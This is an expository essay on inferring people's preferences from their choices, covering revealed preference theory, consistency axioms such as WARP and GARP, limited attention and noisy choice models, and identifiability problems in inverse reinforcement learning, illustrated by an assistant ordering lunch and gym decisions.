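# When preferences inferred from choices match people's actual preferences

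## Attributed preferences and actual preferences

Preference inference is working out what people prefer from what they do, especially what they choose. Economists use household spending to estimate how much people value clean water, relatives decide on treatment for a patient who can no longer speak, and AI systems use earlier clicks to pick products and routes for users. All of them act on preferences they attribute to someone else, and those attributions can be wrong. Whether an attribution is wrong depends on how the observer made the inference and, less obviously, on what it means to have a preference.

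A preference is a comparison between options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that "Mary prefers to go dancing" leaves something out, since she must prefer dancing to some alternative. Enough of these comparisons make a ranking, which economists usually write down as numbers called utilities, with higher numbers for options ranked higher. Hausman's example is a woman who lists foods on lined paper, with her favourites at the top and ties on the same line, and then numbers the lines. She can use any numbers that rise towards the top, so utility in this sense shows only an option's place in the ranking and does not measure pleasure or usefulness.

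Suppose Ana orders lunch from a café that sells a salad, a pasta dish and a burger. A software assistant logs her orders for a month, then orders for her. The menu, the set of options available when she chooses, changes from day to day because the café sometimes runs out of things. When all three dishes are available, Ana takes the salad. When the salad has run out, she takes the pasta. The assistant concludes that she ranks salad above pasta and pasta above the burger. Ana is the chooser, the person whose preferences are in question, and the assistant is the observer, the one inferring them. Her attributed preferences are the ranking the assistant infers, and her actual preferences are how she herself ranks the dishes.

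### Working backwards from choices

Ana's preferences are only one of the causes of her orders. She also has beliefs, for instance about what is on today and what is in it. And she has some way of getting from preferences, beliefs and a menu to an order, which is her choice rule. The rule covers her habits and mistakes as well as her careful decisions. In symbols:

choice = f(preferences, beliefs, menu)

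where f is the choice rule. The observer runs this backwards. It sees the menu and the choice, supplies the beliefs and the rule by assumption, and looks for a ranking that would have produced the recorded choices.

Economists usually assume that people know their options and maximize utility, meaning that they never choose an option when they rank another available one higher. Under those assumptions, the log implies that Ana ranks salad first, then pasta, then burger. But suppose Ana thinks the burgers sell out before noon and never checks. Then her month of orders shows that she ranks salad above pasta, but not where she ranks the burger, which might be her favourite. Or suppose she taps whatever the café's app lists first. Then her orders reflect the app's layout rather than her preferences.

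Hausman uses the example of Romeo to show that inferring preferences from choices requires assumptions about beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could in fact still elope with her. An observer who assumes that Romeo knew his options has to conclude that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet. Hausman also discusses a study by Henderson and colleagues, who used what Kenyans would pay to protect their water sources to calculate what they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. That calculation depends on what the parents believe about the causes of diarrhoea. Similarly, an observer who wants to infer beliefs from choices has to assume something about preferences.

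### What counts as a match

Attributed preferences match actual preferences when both rank the relevant options in the same order, which is enough for many purposes. If the assistant has Ana's ranking right and she just wants her highest-ranked available dish, it will choose correctly from every menu the café can offer.

When outcomes are uncertain, an assistant needs to know how strongly Ana prefers one dish to another, not just how she ranks them. Suppose the salad has a utility of 1 for her and the burger 0, while the pasta could be worth either 0.9 or 0.1. Her ranking is the same in both cases. The assistant can order pasta for certain, or try a second café that has an even chance of having salad and otherwise sells only burgers. The second café has an expected utility of 0.5, so the assistant should order the pasta if it is worth 0.9 to Ana and try the café if the pasta is worth 0.1.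 It can't work out which to do from her ranking alone.

To learn the strength of a preference, an observer can look for the odds at which the chooser stops caring. If Ana is indifferent between pasta for certain and a gamble that gives her salad with probability p and a burger otherwise, then

U(pasta) = p × U(salad) + (1 − p) × U(burger)

and with the salad at 1 and the burger at 0, the utility of the pasta is just p. This works only if her preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. If they do, Hausman notes, the resulting scale is like a temperature scale. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but comparisons between differences are meaningful.

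A weaker standard requires only that the attributed preferences lead to the same decisions as the actual ones in the cases that will come up. Suppose the assistant wrongly ranks the burger above the pasta. As long as the café always has salad, the assistant will still order correctly. That may be all a delegate, meaning a person or system that chooses on someone's behalf, needs from day to day. But if the salad runs out, the assistant will order the burger when the person would prefer the pasta.

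### Three accounts of what the actual preferences are

So far "the preferences Ana has" has gone unexplained, and people who study preference disagree about it.

From 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson tried to do without inner states, because the empiricism of the time had made talk of subjective preference look unscientific. He showed, some technicalities aside, that if a person's choices meet a consistency condition, an economist can construct a complete ranking from the choices alone. According to revealed preference theory, which grew out of this result, Ana's preferring salad to pasta just means that she chooses salad, and never pasta, when both are on the menu, so the ranking is not a guess about something in her head.

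On this view, Ana's preferences are just the pattern in her orders, so the assistant's ranking, which summarises those orders, matches them almost automatically. Only its predictions can fail, for example when the café offers two dishes she has never had to choose between. If her orders are inconsistent, there may be no preferences to match. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, imagine buying a present for a friend who picks x when offered x or y, but picks y when offered x, y or z. They hold that standard revealed preference theory does not determine whether to give x or y, and that anyone who ranks x against y here is bringing in a value judgement from outside.

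Hausman has two main objections to defining preferences by people's actual choices. First, people have preferences about things they never get to choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy cannot choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but nobody could predict whether he will propose without knowing that he would prefer her to accept. Defining preferences by what people would choose if they could would cover such cases, but hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than states of mind, so this definition gives up Samuelson's aim of relying only on observable behavior. Second, people choose things they rank lower when they are wrong about what is available. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, although he would rather live with her.

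Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against the view but grants that it still has considerable influence among economists and has recently won new defenders among philosophers. One of them, Vredenburgh (2020), responds in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* to the objection that explaining choices by a pattern in choices is circular, arguing that the objection rests on the wrong view of explanation. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) addresses the problem of beliefs. It concedes that beliefs matter, but only for settling which options a person should count as choosing between. On this treatment, Romeo chose between death and life without Juliet, and his choice reveals a preference between those two. Hausman replies that choices themselves then can't be observed without information about beliefs. That seems right, and it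 is what matters in practice for an observer. Whether Thoma or Hausman has the better definition, the assistant has to know which options Ana thought she had before it can say what she chose.

On the second account, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. For Hausman, it is a person's ranking of options by everything she considers relevant, and it leads to action only in combination with her beliefs. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which are widely accepted as real although nobody sees them directly. They argue that scientists normally accept the entities their best theories posit, and that the best theories of decision-making posit preferences and beliefs. They also separate two claims that are often both called revealed preference. The first is that economists should use only choices as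 evidence, and the second is that preferences are nothing beyond those choices. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, and an assistant that has only a log as evidence but is meant to please Ana is in roughly that position.

An attribution can fit every recorded choice and still be false. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. If the large apple is removed, the guest takes the small one. At home the same person would take the biggest. Politeness would explain this, but so would other hypotheses, including a complicated set of preferences about apples chosen in company. The choices alone don't show which hypothesis is correct. Dietrich and List think there is still a fact of the matter, and that an observer could get closer to it by asking the guest or by watching how the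 guest chooses elsewhere. They allow that when choices involve no risk and are perfectly consistent, exactly one ranking fits, and the dispute with Samuelson's followers is then mostly about metaphysics.

What a choice reveals depends on how the observer describes the option chosen. According to *Private and Public Preferences*, the claim that actions reveal preferences is a truism on one reading and false on another. A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but this doesn't show that he wants a new government, since he may just think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, if Ana eats with colleagues who all order salad, her orders show that she prefers salad in that company, but not what she would like when she works from home. Hausman's definition counts the company as part of what she is ranking, so the assistant's error would be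 logging "salad" when the option was "salad with colleagues watching". This all assumes that Ana has a ranking before anyone offers her lunch. Some psychologists doubt that, because they think people often construct their preferences at the moment of choice.

The third account corrects the person's own ranking. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best one. Medicine A would cure him and B would do almost nothing. Ron's choices and his words both favour B. His informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Harsanyi argues that in ethics and welfare economics the informed preference is the one to go by. Writers often put the distinction as one between manifest and true preferences. (Harsanyi's own label for what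 Ron shows is "actual", which is awkward, because on this account the informed preference is the one an observer should be trying to match.)

Besides requiring adequate information, Harsanyi sets aside preferences he calls spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's apparent wish to wash again, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. He takes a drug addict's real preference to be whatever the addict decides after careful thought, even if that is to keep using the drug. If the addict decides that he would be better off without it and seems serious, say by seeking medical help, Harsanyi counts that as his real preference even if he keeps giving in.

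An informed preference is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it directly, and it is hard to say how much information it should require. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes preferences that people can form from accurate information and considered judgement from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Critics of the ideal version object that a fully informed Ana might be so different from the real Ana that her preferences would have little bearing on what is good for the real Ana. Fumagalli defends only the more modest version, in which the information required can vary with the person and the choice. This version is more plausible, but somebody still has to decide how much information is enough, and they can't infer that from Ana's lunch orders.

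Whether an assistant has inferred someone's preferences correctly can depend on which account of preference is used. Suppose Ana's doctor has told her to cut down on salt. She orders the salad because she thinks it is the least salty dish, but the dressing makes it the saltiest. If her preferences are the pattern in her orders, she prefers the salad, and an assistant that keeps ordering it is making no error. If her preferences are the ranking in her head, the assistant has the ranking right but has missed the preference for less salt behind it, so it will be wrong once she learns how salty the salad is. On Harsanyi's account, the assistant is already wrong, because Ana would not prefer the salad if she knew how salty it was.

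For the assistant's ranking to match Ana's, her choices must be consistent enough for some ranking to fit them. The assistant must have the right choice rule, including how much of what she does is chance and how far ahead she looks. It must also know what she believed about her options and the circumstances in which she chose. It must correctly identify which choices were mistakes, which matters a great deal if preference is more than the pattern of choice but hardly arises if it is only that pattern. If someone acting for Ana made the recorded choices, that delegate must have followed her preferences rather than its own.

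## When consistent choices reveal a ranking

A ranking can fit all of Ana's orders only if she does not reverse herself. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. If Ana takes one dish while a second is available, she never takes the second from a menu that still has the first. A version that allows for ties lets her accept several dishes from one menu. It requires that if she accepts one dish while a second is available, then whenever she accepts the second from a menu that has both, she also accepts the first. The friend in Chambers and Hayashi's gift example breaks the axiom by switching from x to y once z is available.

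Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen showed that a person's choices from every possible menu satisfy the axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking explains them all, as Schenone describes in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023). A complete ranking compares any two options. In a transitive one, if salad is above pasta and pasta is above the burger, then salad is above the burger. There is only one such ranking, and an observer can find it from the person's choices on menus of two options.

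*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference* (Wakker, 1989) gives a version of Arrow's result that needs only the menus of two and three, not every menu. Menus of two aren't enough by themselves. Suppose Ana takes salad over pasta, pasta over the burger, and the burger over salad. No ranking fits these choices, but they don't break the weak axiom, because no two of the dishes have appeared together more than once. If she then chooses from a menu with all three, she will break the axiom whichever dish she takes. If she takes the salad, for example, she passes up the burger, which she took when the choice was between those two.

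This is a lot of data for a real log. A café with twenty dishes has 190 possible menus of two and 1,140 menus of three. An assistant that assumes Ana is consistent could get her whole ranking from nineteen menus, by starting with the full menu and removing each dish she chooses, but those choices would give it no evidence that she is consistent.

When some menus are missing, the observer has to rule out cycles of every length. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that if there are no cycles, at least one ranking fits, and there may be several. Wakker proves the result by drawing an arrow from each chosen option to the options available with it. If the arrows don't connect two options in either direction, Wakker adds one, which can point either way. For example, if the café never runs out of salad, Ana's log has no arrows between the pasta and the burger.

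Choices can break the axiom in two ways, and Schenone gives an example of each. In the first, a shopper's choices between pairs of fruits rank four fruits, with apples at the top and dates at the bottom, but the shopper is willing to take dates when all four are available. The ranking therefore fails to explain a choice from a larger menu. In the second, a traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, but is happy with either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. From all three, the traveller accepts Amsterdam or Korea. That fits the choices between pairs, but those choices don't form a ranking, because two places that both tie with Korea should tie with each other.

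### Purchases at given prices

A shopper's menu is everything they can afford, so an observer who knows the prices can work out what the shopper turned down. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) give the standard definitions in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A bundle of goods that someone buys is revealed preferred to any bundle that would have cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred to any that would have cost less. The strict definition assumes that the shopper could always have found a use for the leftover money. Without some assumption like this, we couldn't test whether choices are consistent, because someone indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

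The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. With only two goods, ruling out reversals between pairs of purchases also rules out longer cycles, a result that *Transitivity of preferences* credits to Rose in 1958. With more goods, an observer has to check for longer cycles separately.

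Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear.

| | Cost of 1 apple, 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples, 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 (bought) |

On each day the other day's bundle was cheaper than the one the shopper bought, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which GARP forbids. On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's bundle of two apples and a pear, and spent the change on a third apple. If more fruit is better, the shopper must rank Monday's bundle above Tuesday's. By the same argument, Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite.

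Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only test a finite set of purchases has to pass. If they satisfy it, then there is a utility function that explains every one of them, and this function is continuous, always rises when the shopper gets more, and is concave, which roughly means that extra goods never add utility at an increasing rate. The proof builds the function from the purchases themselves. It looks for a utility level u for each purchase, and a positive weight λ that converts money into utility, such that for any two purchases s and t

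u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t]

If such numbers exist, the utility of any bundle x is the smallest value, across all purchases t, of

u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of x at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t]

For the shopper above, the first inequality requires the utility of Tuesday's bundle to be at least λ(Monday) below that of Monday's, and the utility of Monday's bundle to be at least λ(Tuesday) below that of Tuesday's. Both weights are positive, so no utilities can satisfy both requirements.

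Now suppose that at Monday's prices the shopper buys three apples and one pear, and at Tuesday's prices one apple and three pears. Each purchase costs 5, and the other bundle would have cost 7. The shopper could not afford either bundle on the day they bought the other, so GARP holds and the purchases don't show which one they prefer. With both weights set to 1, Afriat's inequalities require only that the two utilities differ by no more than 2. If the observer gives Monday's bundle 1 and Tuesday's 0, the formula produces a utility function that explains both purchases and ranks Monday's bundle higher. Swapping the two numbers produces one that also explains both purchases but ranks Tuesday's bundle higher, so an assistant that had to bring home one of the two bundles would be guessing. More generally, according to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), unless the purchases reveal one bundle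 preferred to another, directly or through a chain, some preference that fits the purchases ranks the second bundle strictly higher.

The recovered function also doesn't measure strength of preference, because its values are only ordinal, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out. Its concave shape doesn't show that the shopper prefers a mixture of apples and pears to a lot of one, either. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) notes that at ordinary fixed prices, any purchases that some such utility function can explain also fit a person who likes mixtures, and that Philip Reny extended this result to infinitely many purchases in 2015. An observer therefore couldn't tell that someone really prefers extremes, even from infinitely many purchases at such prices.

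### Consistent choices that give the wrong ranking

Suppose Ana always takes the first dish on the menu, and the café always prints salad, then pasta, then the burger, leaving out whatever has run out. She takes the pasta only when there is no salad, and the burger only when there is neither. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom, and the only ranking that explains them is the printed order. A longer log would not help the assistant tell her habit from a preference, because someone who did rank the dishes that way would make the same choices from every menu the café prints.

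The assistant has made no mistake if her preferences are just the pattern in her orders, but if they are a ranking in her head, the salad could be the dish she likes least. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe someone who gets the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and always takes the one on top, whatever is in it. They also imagine a person with clear desires who acts to satisfy them as little as possible, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. That person's choices pass every test of consistency, but the ranking an observer infers from them is the reverse of the real one.

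The café could reveal Ana's habit by shuffling the menu. If she takes the salad on Monday and the burger on Tuesday, when the same three dishes are listed in a different order, then either the order affects her choice or her choices vary for some other reason. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should use information about order when they can see it, and they study choices from lists rather than sets. One example they use is Herbert Simon's satisficing rule, in which a person takes the first option that is good enough. If someone follows this rule, shuffling the menu shows an observer which dishes are good enough for them.

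Shuffling the menu works less well for Ana. She orders whichever dish is listed first, so an assistant that pooled her orders from shuffled menus would conclude that she likes all three equally. That may be wrong too, because she might love pasta and never read past the first line. Shuffling also would not help with the person who always chooses what they like least, because the observer would need evidence besides the choices to detect this.

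### When the menu changes what a choice means

People can also break the weak axiom while knowing exactly what they want. Sen's dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. The guest is following the same rule both times, which is to leave the biggest apple for someone else. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that the idea of consistency within choices is confused, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside it, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

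People can also learn from the menu itself. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a person accepts an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's home but stays away when offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine shows what kind of home it is. Schenone retells a similar example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner chooses chicken over steak tartare, but orders the steak tartare when frog legs are also on the menu, because a restaurant that serves frog legs is probably a good one.

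Defenders of the axiom can reply that the observer has described the options badly, because the dinner guest never faced the same choice twice. Taking the medium apple is polite when a larger one is left and greedy when it is the largest left, so a person can consistently rank the two acts differently. Tea in an ordinary home and tea in a home with cocaine are also different options, and the invited person may rank staying away between them.

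This seems to be the right description of what the guest is doing. But once the observer describes each option by what else was available, the two menus have no options in common, and nothing the guest does could break the axiom. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who complained in 1975 that without constraints "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms". The theory then rules out no behaviour. The observer also can't infer anything about one menu from a choice made on another, because every menu has its own options.

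Philosophers have tried to limit redescription. John Broome would let an observer treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. James Dreier objects that the person may not have the preference that would make sense of their choices, and proposes asking them which differences they care about. Baccelli and Mongin think it better to use people's actual preferences, but warn that these are hard to establish in complicated cases. This is a serious difficulty for an observer with only a log of choices, because it has to know some of the chooser's preferences before it can describe the options whose ranking it wants to infer.

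An observer can regain some testability by settling on the rule before seeing more choices. Bossert and Suzumura, whose work Baccelli and Mongin examine, list the options that a norm forbids on each menu and apply the usual theory to the rest. If the guest may not take the largest apple, the guest took the bigger of two permitted apples in the first case. In the second case the norm permitted only the small apple, so taking it shows nothing about taste. Baccelli and Mongin object that the consistency condition holds only because it has nothing to apply to, since the medium apple is permitted on one menu and forbidden on the other. That is true of these two choices, but the same norm and a taste for big apples together predict that the guest will take the second largest of four apples, and a different choice would contradict that prediction.

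### Options the chooser does not notice

The weak axiom also assumes that people consider everything on the menu. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study a chooser who has a fixed ranking but picks the best option among those she notices. If she could overlook anything at any time, her choices would fit every ranking, because she might have noticed only the option she took. They therefore assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices. For instance, someone who looks only at the first page of search results still notices the same results when one on the second page disappears.

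With that restriction, some reversals are evidence of preference. Suppose Ana takes the salad from the full menu, but takes the pasta when the burger has run out. If she had not noticed the burger, removing it would not have changed which dishes she noticed, and she would have taken the salad again. So she noticed the burger and still took the salad, which means she prefers the salad to the burger. In general, if removing an option the person did not choose changes their choice, they had noticed that option and preferred what they first chose. The friend with the gift picks y from x, y and z, but switches to x when z is removed. On this model, the friend prefers y to z, but that still doesn't settle whether to give x or y.

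An observer can now also learn something from the earlier cycle. Suppose Ana takes salad over pasta, pasta over the burger and the burger over salad, and takes the salad when all three are available. Removing the pasta from the full menu makes her switch from the salad to the burger, so she must have noticed the pasta and ranked the salad above it. Her choices don't settle where the burger ranks. She may like it best but overlook it whenever there is pasta on the menu, or like it least and overlook the salad when there is no pasta. Masatlioglu and colleagues count a preference as revealed only if every ranking that could explain the choices agrees on it. They prove that these revealed preferences are exactly the ones an observer can infer from such reversals, and those that follow from them by transitivity.

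Their supermarket example shows how much this can differ from the obvious reading of a log. A shop has two aisles, and each holds at most two products. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and t goes into the first aisle only if there is room after the other products are placed. One customer visits only the first aisle and likes t best, then x, then z, then y. When all four products are in stock, she finds y and z there and buys z. When y sells out, x takes its place and she buys x. When z sells out too, she finds x and t and buys t.

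She switched from z to x when y was removed, so she prefers z to y. She then switched from x to t when z was removed, so she prefers x to z. It follows, correctly, that she prefers x to y, even though she never buys x when y is in stock and buys y when those are the only two options. A rival method that ranks options without a model of how people choose would put y above x. The reversals don't show where t ranks, although it is her favourite.

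If the preferences the model infers from a person's choices form a cycle, the model fails, because no ranking combined with a permitted pattern of attention can explain those choices. But the restriction on attention is an assumption about the person, and it is sometimes false. A shopper looking at a crowded shelf may overlook two products, then notice one of them when the other is gone. If she then buys it, the observer would wrongly conclude that she had considered the missing product and turned it down.

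If Ana always satisfies the weak axiom, an observer can't use this model to infer any of her preferences, because removing a dish she did not choose never changes what she orders. As Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge, the observer can't tell whether she considers every dish and chooses the best, or notices only the one she chooses.

The model can mislead in a different way when applied to Sen's guest. Removing the large apple changes the guest's choice from medium to small, so an observer who assumes limited attention will conclude that the guest prefers the medium apple to the large one. That conclusion reasonably describes what the guest prefers to take in company, but an assistant that used it to stock the guest's kitchen would buy medium apples when the guest would rather eat large ones.

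## Noisy choices and choices over time

People often choose differently from the same menu on different days. Suppose the café has pasta and salad every day, and over a hundred days Ana chooses pasta 73 times and salad 27 times. The only ranking that fits all her orders is a tie, but a tie doesn't explain why she chooses pasta so much more often. To infer anything better from her log, the assistant has to assume something about why her choices vary.

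The most common assumption is the Luce rule, after the psychologist Duncan Luce. Economists call it the logit rule and computer scientists call it the softmax. It makes better options more likely without making any of them certain. The probability that Ana chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / [the sum of exp(β × u(b)) over every option b on the menu]

where u is utility and β is the noise parameter. A higher β means less noise. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she takes her favourite almost every time. With only two options, the formula becomes

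P(pasta over salad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [u(pasta) − u(salad)]))

There is more than one explanation for the noise. In the economists' version, Ana makes no mistakes. Each dish has a fixed utility plus a part that changes daily and that only she can see, and she takes the dish with the highest total. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this produces the Luce rule if the daily parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a kind of skewed bell curve. In machine learning, the usual explanation is that the chooser gets a bonus for varying her actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour if both use the same scale, so we can't tell them apart by looking at a log of choices.

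A third interpretation is that Ana ordered the 27 salads by mistake. If so, an assistant that always orders pasta will choose better than she does. But if her tastes really vary from day to day, that assistant will get her the wrong lunch about a quarter of the time.

Under the Luce rule, the odds of choosing pasta over salad are exp(β × [u(pasta) − u(salad)]), regardless of what else is on the menu. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ana's odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and they should stay the same if the café adds a burger. The burger would therefore have to reduce her orders of both dishes by the same percentage.

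That is implausible when some of the options are nearly the same. Suppose the café starts serving its pasta in three shapes, and Ana doesn't care which she gets. She would presumably still take the salad on about 27 days in a hundred, and each shape on about 24. But the Luce rule, applied to her earlier orders, predicts that she will take the salad on only 11. Worse, an observer that sees only her choices from the new menu and assumes the Luce rule will conclude that she prefers the salad to every shape of pasta, when she actually prefers any of them to the salad.

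### Strong preferences or careful choices

Even if Ana does follow the Luce rule, her choices don't show how strongly she prefers pasta. Taking the logarithm of her odds gives

β × [u(pasta) − u(salad)] = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

so the log fixes the product of the noise parameter and the utility difference, but neither of them separately. She may have a slight preference and choose carefully, with a difference of 0.1 and a β of 10. Or she may have a strong preference and choose carelessly, with a difference of 10 and a β of 0.1.

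If the assistant acts only for Ana, and her noise is the same for every choice, this is harmless. Multiplying all her utilities by ten and dividing β by ten changes none of the predictions, and the unit of utility is arbitrary anyway. The assistant can still compare the sizes of utility differences. If Ana takes pasta over the burger 88% of the time, the product for that pair is about 2, so the gap between pasta and burger is twice the gap between pasta and salad. The rule then predicts that she will take salad over the burger about 73% of the time, which the assistant can check.

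The noise is useful in this case. If Ana always ordered the pasta, the assistant could learn only her ranking from her orders, and it would need to see her choose among gambles to learn more. Because her choices are noisy, it can estimate the relative strength of her preferences from how often she picks each dish, provided that the same utilities govern her choices among gambles.

The confound does matter when an observer compares people. Suppose there is one portion of pasta left, and Ana's colleague Ben takes pasta over salad 95% of the time, which gives a product of about 3. If Ana and Ben are equally noisy, and their utilities are comparable at all, Ben's preference is three times as strong. But Ben may just pay more attention when ordering, and Ana could care more even though their orders would look the same.

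It also matters when one person's noise varies with the pair of options. Ana might find it easy to compare two familiar salads and hard to compare two curries she has barely tried. If β is 2 for the salads and 0.5 for the curries, then choosing one of the pair 73% of the time means a utility difference of 0.5 between the salads and 2 between the curries. An assistant that assumes a single β will think the two preferences are equally strong. It will still get the order within each pair right, because the better option wins more than half the time at any positive β. (Systematic mistakes, which push choices towards one option, can reverse even that.)

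### When choices have later consequences

Many choices, unlike Ana's choice of lunch, affect what she can choose later. Suppose she decides each month whether to belong to a gym. She is in one of two states, member or non-member, and her action determines her state the next month. A non-member can join or stay out, and a member can stay or cancel. Her preferences are now represented by a reward function, which is a utility function over states and actions. She adds up rewards over time, using a discount factor that sets how much a reward next month counts compared with the same reward now.

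Inverse reinforcement learning means estimating someone's reward function from a record of their states and actions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like distance, traffic and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

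When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000, they noted that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. The simplest is a constant one. If Ana gets the same reward whatever she does, then whatever she did was optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. One kind is representational. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point have changed. Amin and Singh also put the constant reward function in this category, since no evidence can exclude it.

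The rest is experimental, meaning that two reward functions both fit what the observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour in another setting. Amin and Singh prove that an observer can eliminate this kind with a small number of experiments if it can choose what each action leads to. That much control is more realistic for a psychologist building mazes for a mouse than for an assistant with Ana's gym records.

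The constant reward function is a problem only if the observer assumes that people maximize exactly. Someone who follows the Luce rule and gets the same reward from everything will choose at random, so if Ana takes one action much more often than another, her rewards aren't constant. But a less obvious ambiguity remains. Under the Luce rule, Ana's odds depend on the total value of each action, which is

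value of an action = reward now + discount factor × expected value of the next state

The observer can infer the differences between these totals, but not how much of each comes now and how much comes later.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described the resulting ambiguity in 1999. Give each state any number, its potential, and add to the reward for each move

discount factor × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

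This is potential shaping, and it never changes what the person should do. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9, and give non-membership a potential of 0 and membership a potential of 10. Joining then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each month she stays earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and cancelling earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Staying out earns nothing extra. With these additions, Ana seems to love joining gyms, mildly dislike belonging to them and hate cancelling. But the extra rewards cancel out over time, whatever she does:

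| What Ana does | Extra reward at discount factor 0.9 | Extra reward at discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never joins | 0 | 0 |
| Joins, cancels the next month | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Joins, stays one month, then cancels | 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0 | 9 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 6 |
| Joins and never cancels | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

If she starts as a member, the extra rewards always add up to −10, so they don't affect her choices then either. An observer who watched her forever could not tell whether she has these feelings about joining and cancelling.

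The last column uses the same extra rewards with a discount factor of 0.5. These rewards no longer cancel, and they make joining look better than it should by as much as 8. So the two reward functions give the same predictions for Ana but different ones for a less patient person. If the assistant has picked the wrong function, the assistant will fit her past behaviour perfectly but make mistakes when it applies her rewards at a different discount factor.

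Changing what her actions lead to can have the same effect. Suppose the observer credits the extra 9 to applying, because until now everyone who applied became a member. Then the gym starts accepting only half of applicants, by lottery. Applying still earns the full 9, but the later losses that used to offset it come only half the time, so each application is now worth an extra 4.5 on average. Rawat and Rust note more generally that rewards over states and actions can be equivalent in one environment and not in another.

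If a person follows the Luce rule, and the discount factor and environment are known, potential shaping is the only ambiguity in their rewards. Kang gives a short proof of one half of this, that shaping never changes the choices, because it adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state and the Luce rule depends only on differences between values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large the ambiguity is. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers because they must add up to 1 in each state. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, where the observer also learns nothing about situations the person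 never gets into.

A good fit is therefore very weak evidence that the rewards are right. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit the behaviour perfectly by using the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. This amounts to assuming the person never thinks ahead. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make this assumption.

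### Separating rewards now from rewards later

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing one reward in every state. In a study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the cost of a new engine is part of the model, and the analyst estimates everything else relative to it. Kang shows that this is enough to recover all the other rewards, and calls it a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit what behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because if the fixed reward is wrong, the others will be wrong too, and predictions about a changed environment may also be wrong. Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's point matters more to an observer who wants attributed preferences to match actual ones.

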